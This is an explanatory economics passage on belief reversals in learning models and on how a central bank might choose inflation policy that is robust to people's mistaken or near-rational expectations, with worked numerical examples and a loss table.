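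Bouchaud and the economist Roger Farmer found another way for learning to fail. In their model, the chance of an event depends on how likely people think it is, and people gradually forget old evidence. Beliefs seem to settle but occasionally reverse suddenly. If λ is the rate at which people forget, reversals occur at a rate roughly proportional to λe^(−A/λ), where A is a constant. If A is 0.5, halving λ from 0.1 to 0.05 makes reversals about 300 times rarer. An economist who saw only the calm periods could easily mistake them for a permanent equilibrium.

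Bouchaud argues that the burden of proof should fall on those who believe that millions of interacting people quickly reach a single stable equilibrium. He also concedes that there is no "smoking gun", a precise prediction from these models that data have clearly confirmed. The models show what could happen in an economy that resembles them. In many markets, people affect each other mainly through a few prices, which is much simpler than a random game. Suppliers in the crop market can learn the equilibrium however many of them there are.

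### Choosing policy without knowing what people believe

A central bank can't wait for economists to settle the dispute, but it can look for a policy that works tolerably well under a range of beliefs. As an example, suppose that inflation follows the equation of Orphanides and Williams, starts one point above target, and faces no further shocks. The bank gives equal weight to squared deviations of inflation and output, and keeps output below normal by θ times the deviation of inflation from target. The table shows the bank's total loss under rational expectations and under the belief that the deviation will never shrink.

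| θ | Loss under rational expectations | Loss if people expect no decline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.14 | 7.55 |
| 0.6 | 1.62 | 4.90 |
| 0.9 | 1.83 | 4.53 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 4.57 |

A bank that is sure people have rational expectations should choose a θ of about 0.6. One that wants to limit its loss in case people are more pessimistic should choose about 0.9. The higher value reduces its loss by 7.5 per cent if people are pessimistic, but raises it by 13 per cent if they have rational expectations.

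Woodford developed a more general approach, in which people have near-rational expectations. They may misjudge probabilities, but not by too much. Suppose that good and bad cost shocks are equally likely next quarter, and that people put the chance of a bad one at 60 per cent. A standard measure of the distance between the two sets of beliefs, called relative entropy, is

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.02.

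If people put the chance at 80 per cent, the distance is about 0.19, and they would need far fewer observations to discover their mistake. For each possible policy, the bank looks for the beliefs that would do the most damage, with a penalty for beliefs far from its own. It then chooses the policy whose worst case is least bad.

This gives the bank a reason to make inflation more predictable. Suppose it plans to let inflation be 2 per cent after a bad shock and zero after a good one. If the two shocks are equally likely but people put the chance of a bad one at 60 per cent, they expect inflation of 1.2 per cent instead of 1. If the bank had planned for 1.5 and 0.5 per cent, the same misjudgement would raise their forecast only to 1.1. In the New Keynesian model with the earlier numbers, each extra 0.1 percentage points of expected inflation means about 1 per cent less output if the bank keeps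 current inflation unchanged.

The bank should still commit to future policy in advance, and its long-run inflation target stays the same. But after a shock that raises costs, it should let inflation rise less than it would under rational expectations, and promise lower inflation for longer afterwards. Under rational expectations, the best policy eventually returns the price level to where it would have been without the shock. In one numerical example of the robust policy, prices end up below that level by about twice the initial price increase.

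This protection makes output fall more than necessary whenever people's expectations turn out to be rational. The bank also has to decide how wrong those expectations might be, and the theory doesn't provide that number. If the bank allows for almost no error, its policy is nearly the same as the one for rational expectations. If it guards against very large errors, it allows cost shocks almost no immediate effect on inflation, and most of the effect falls on output instead.
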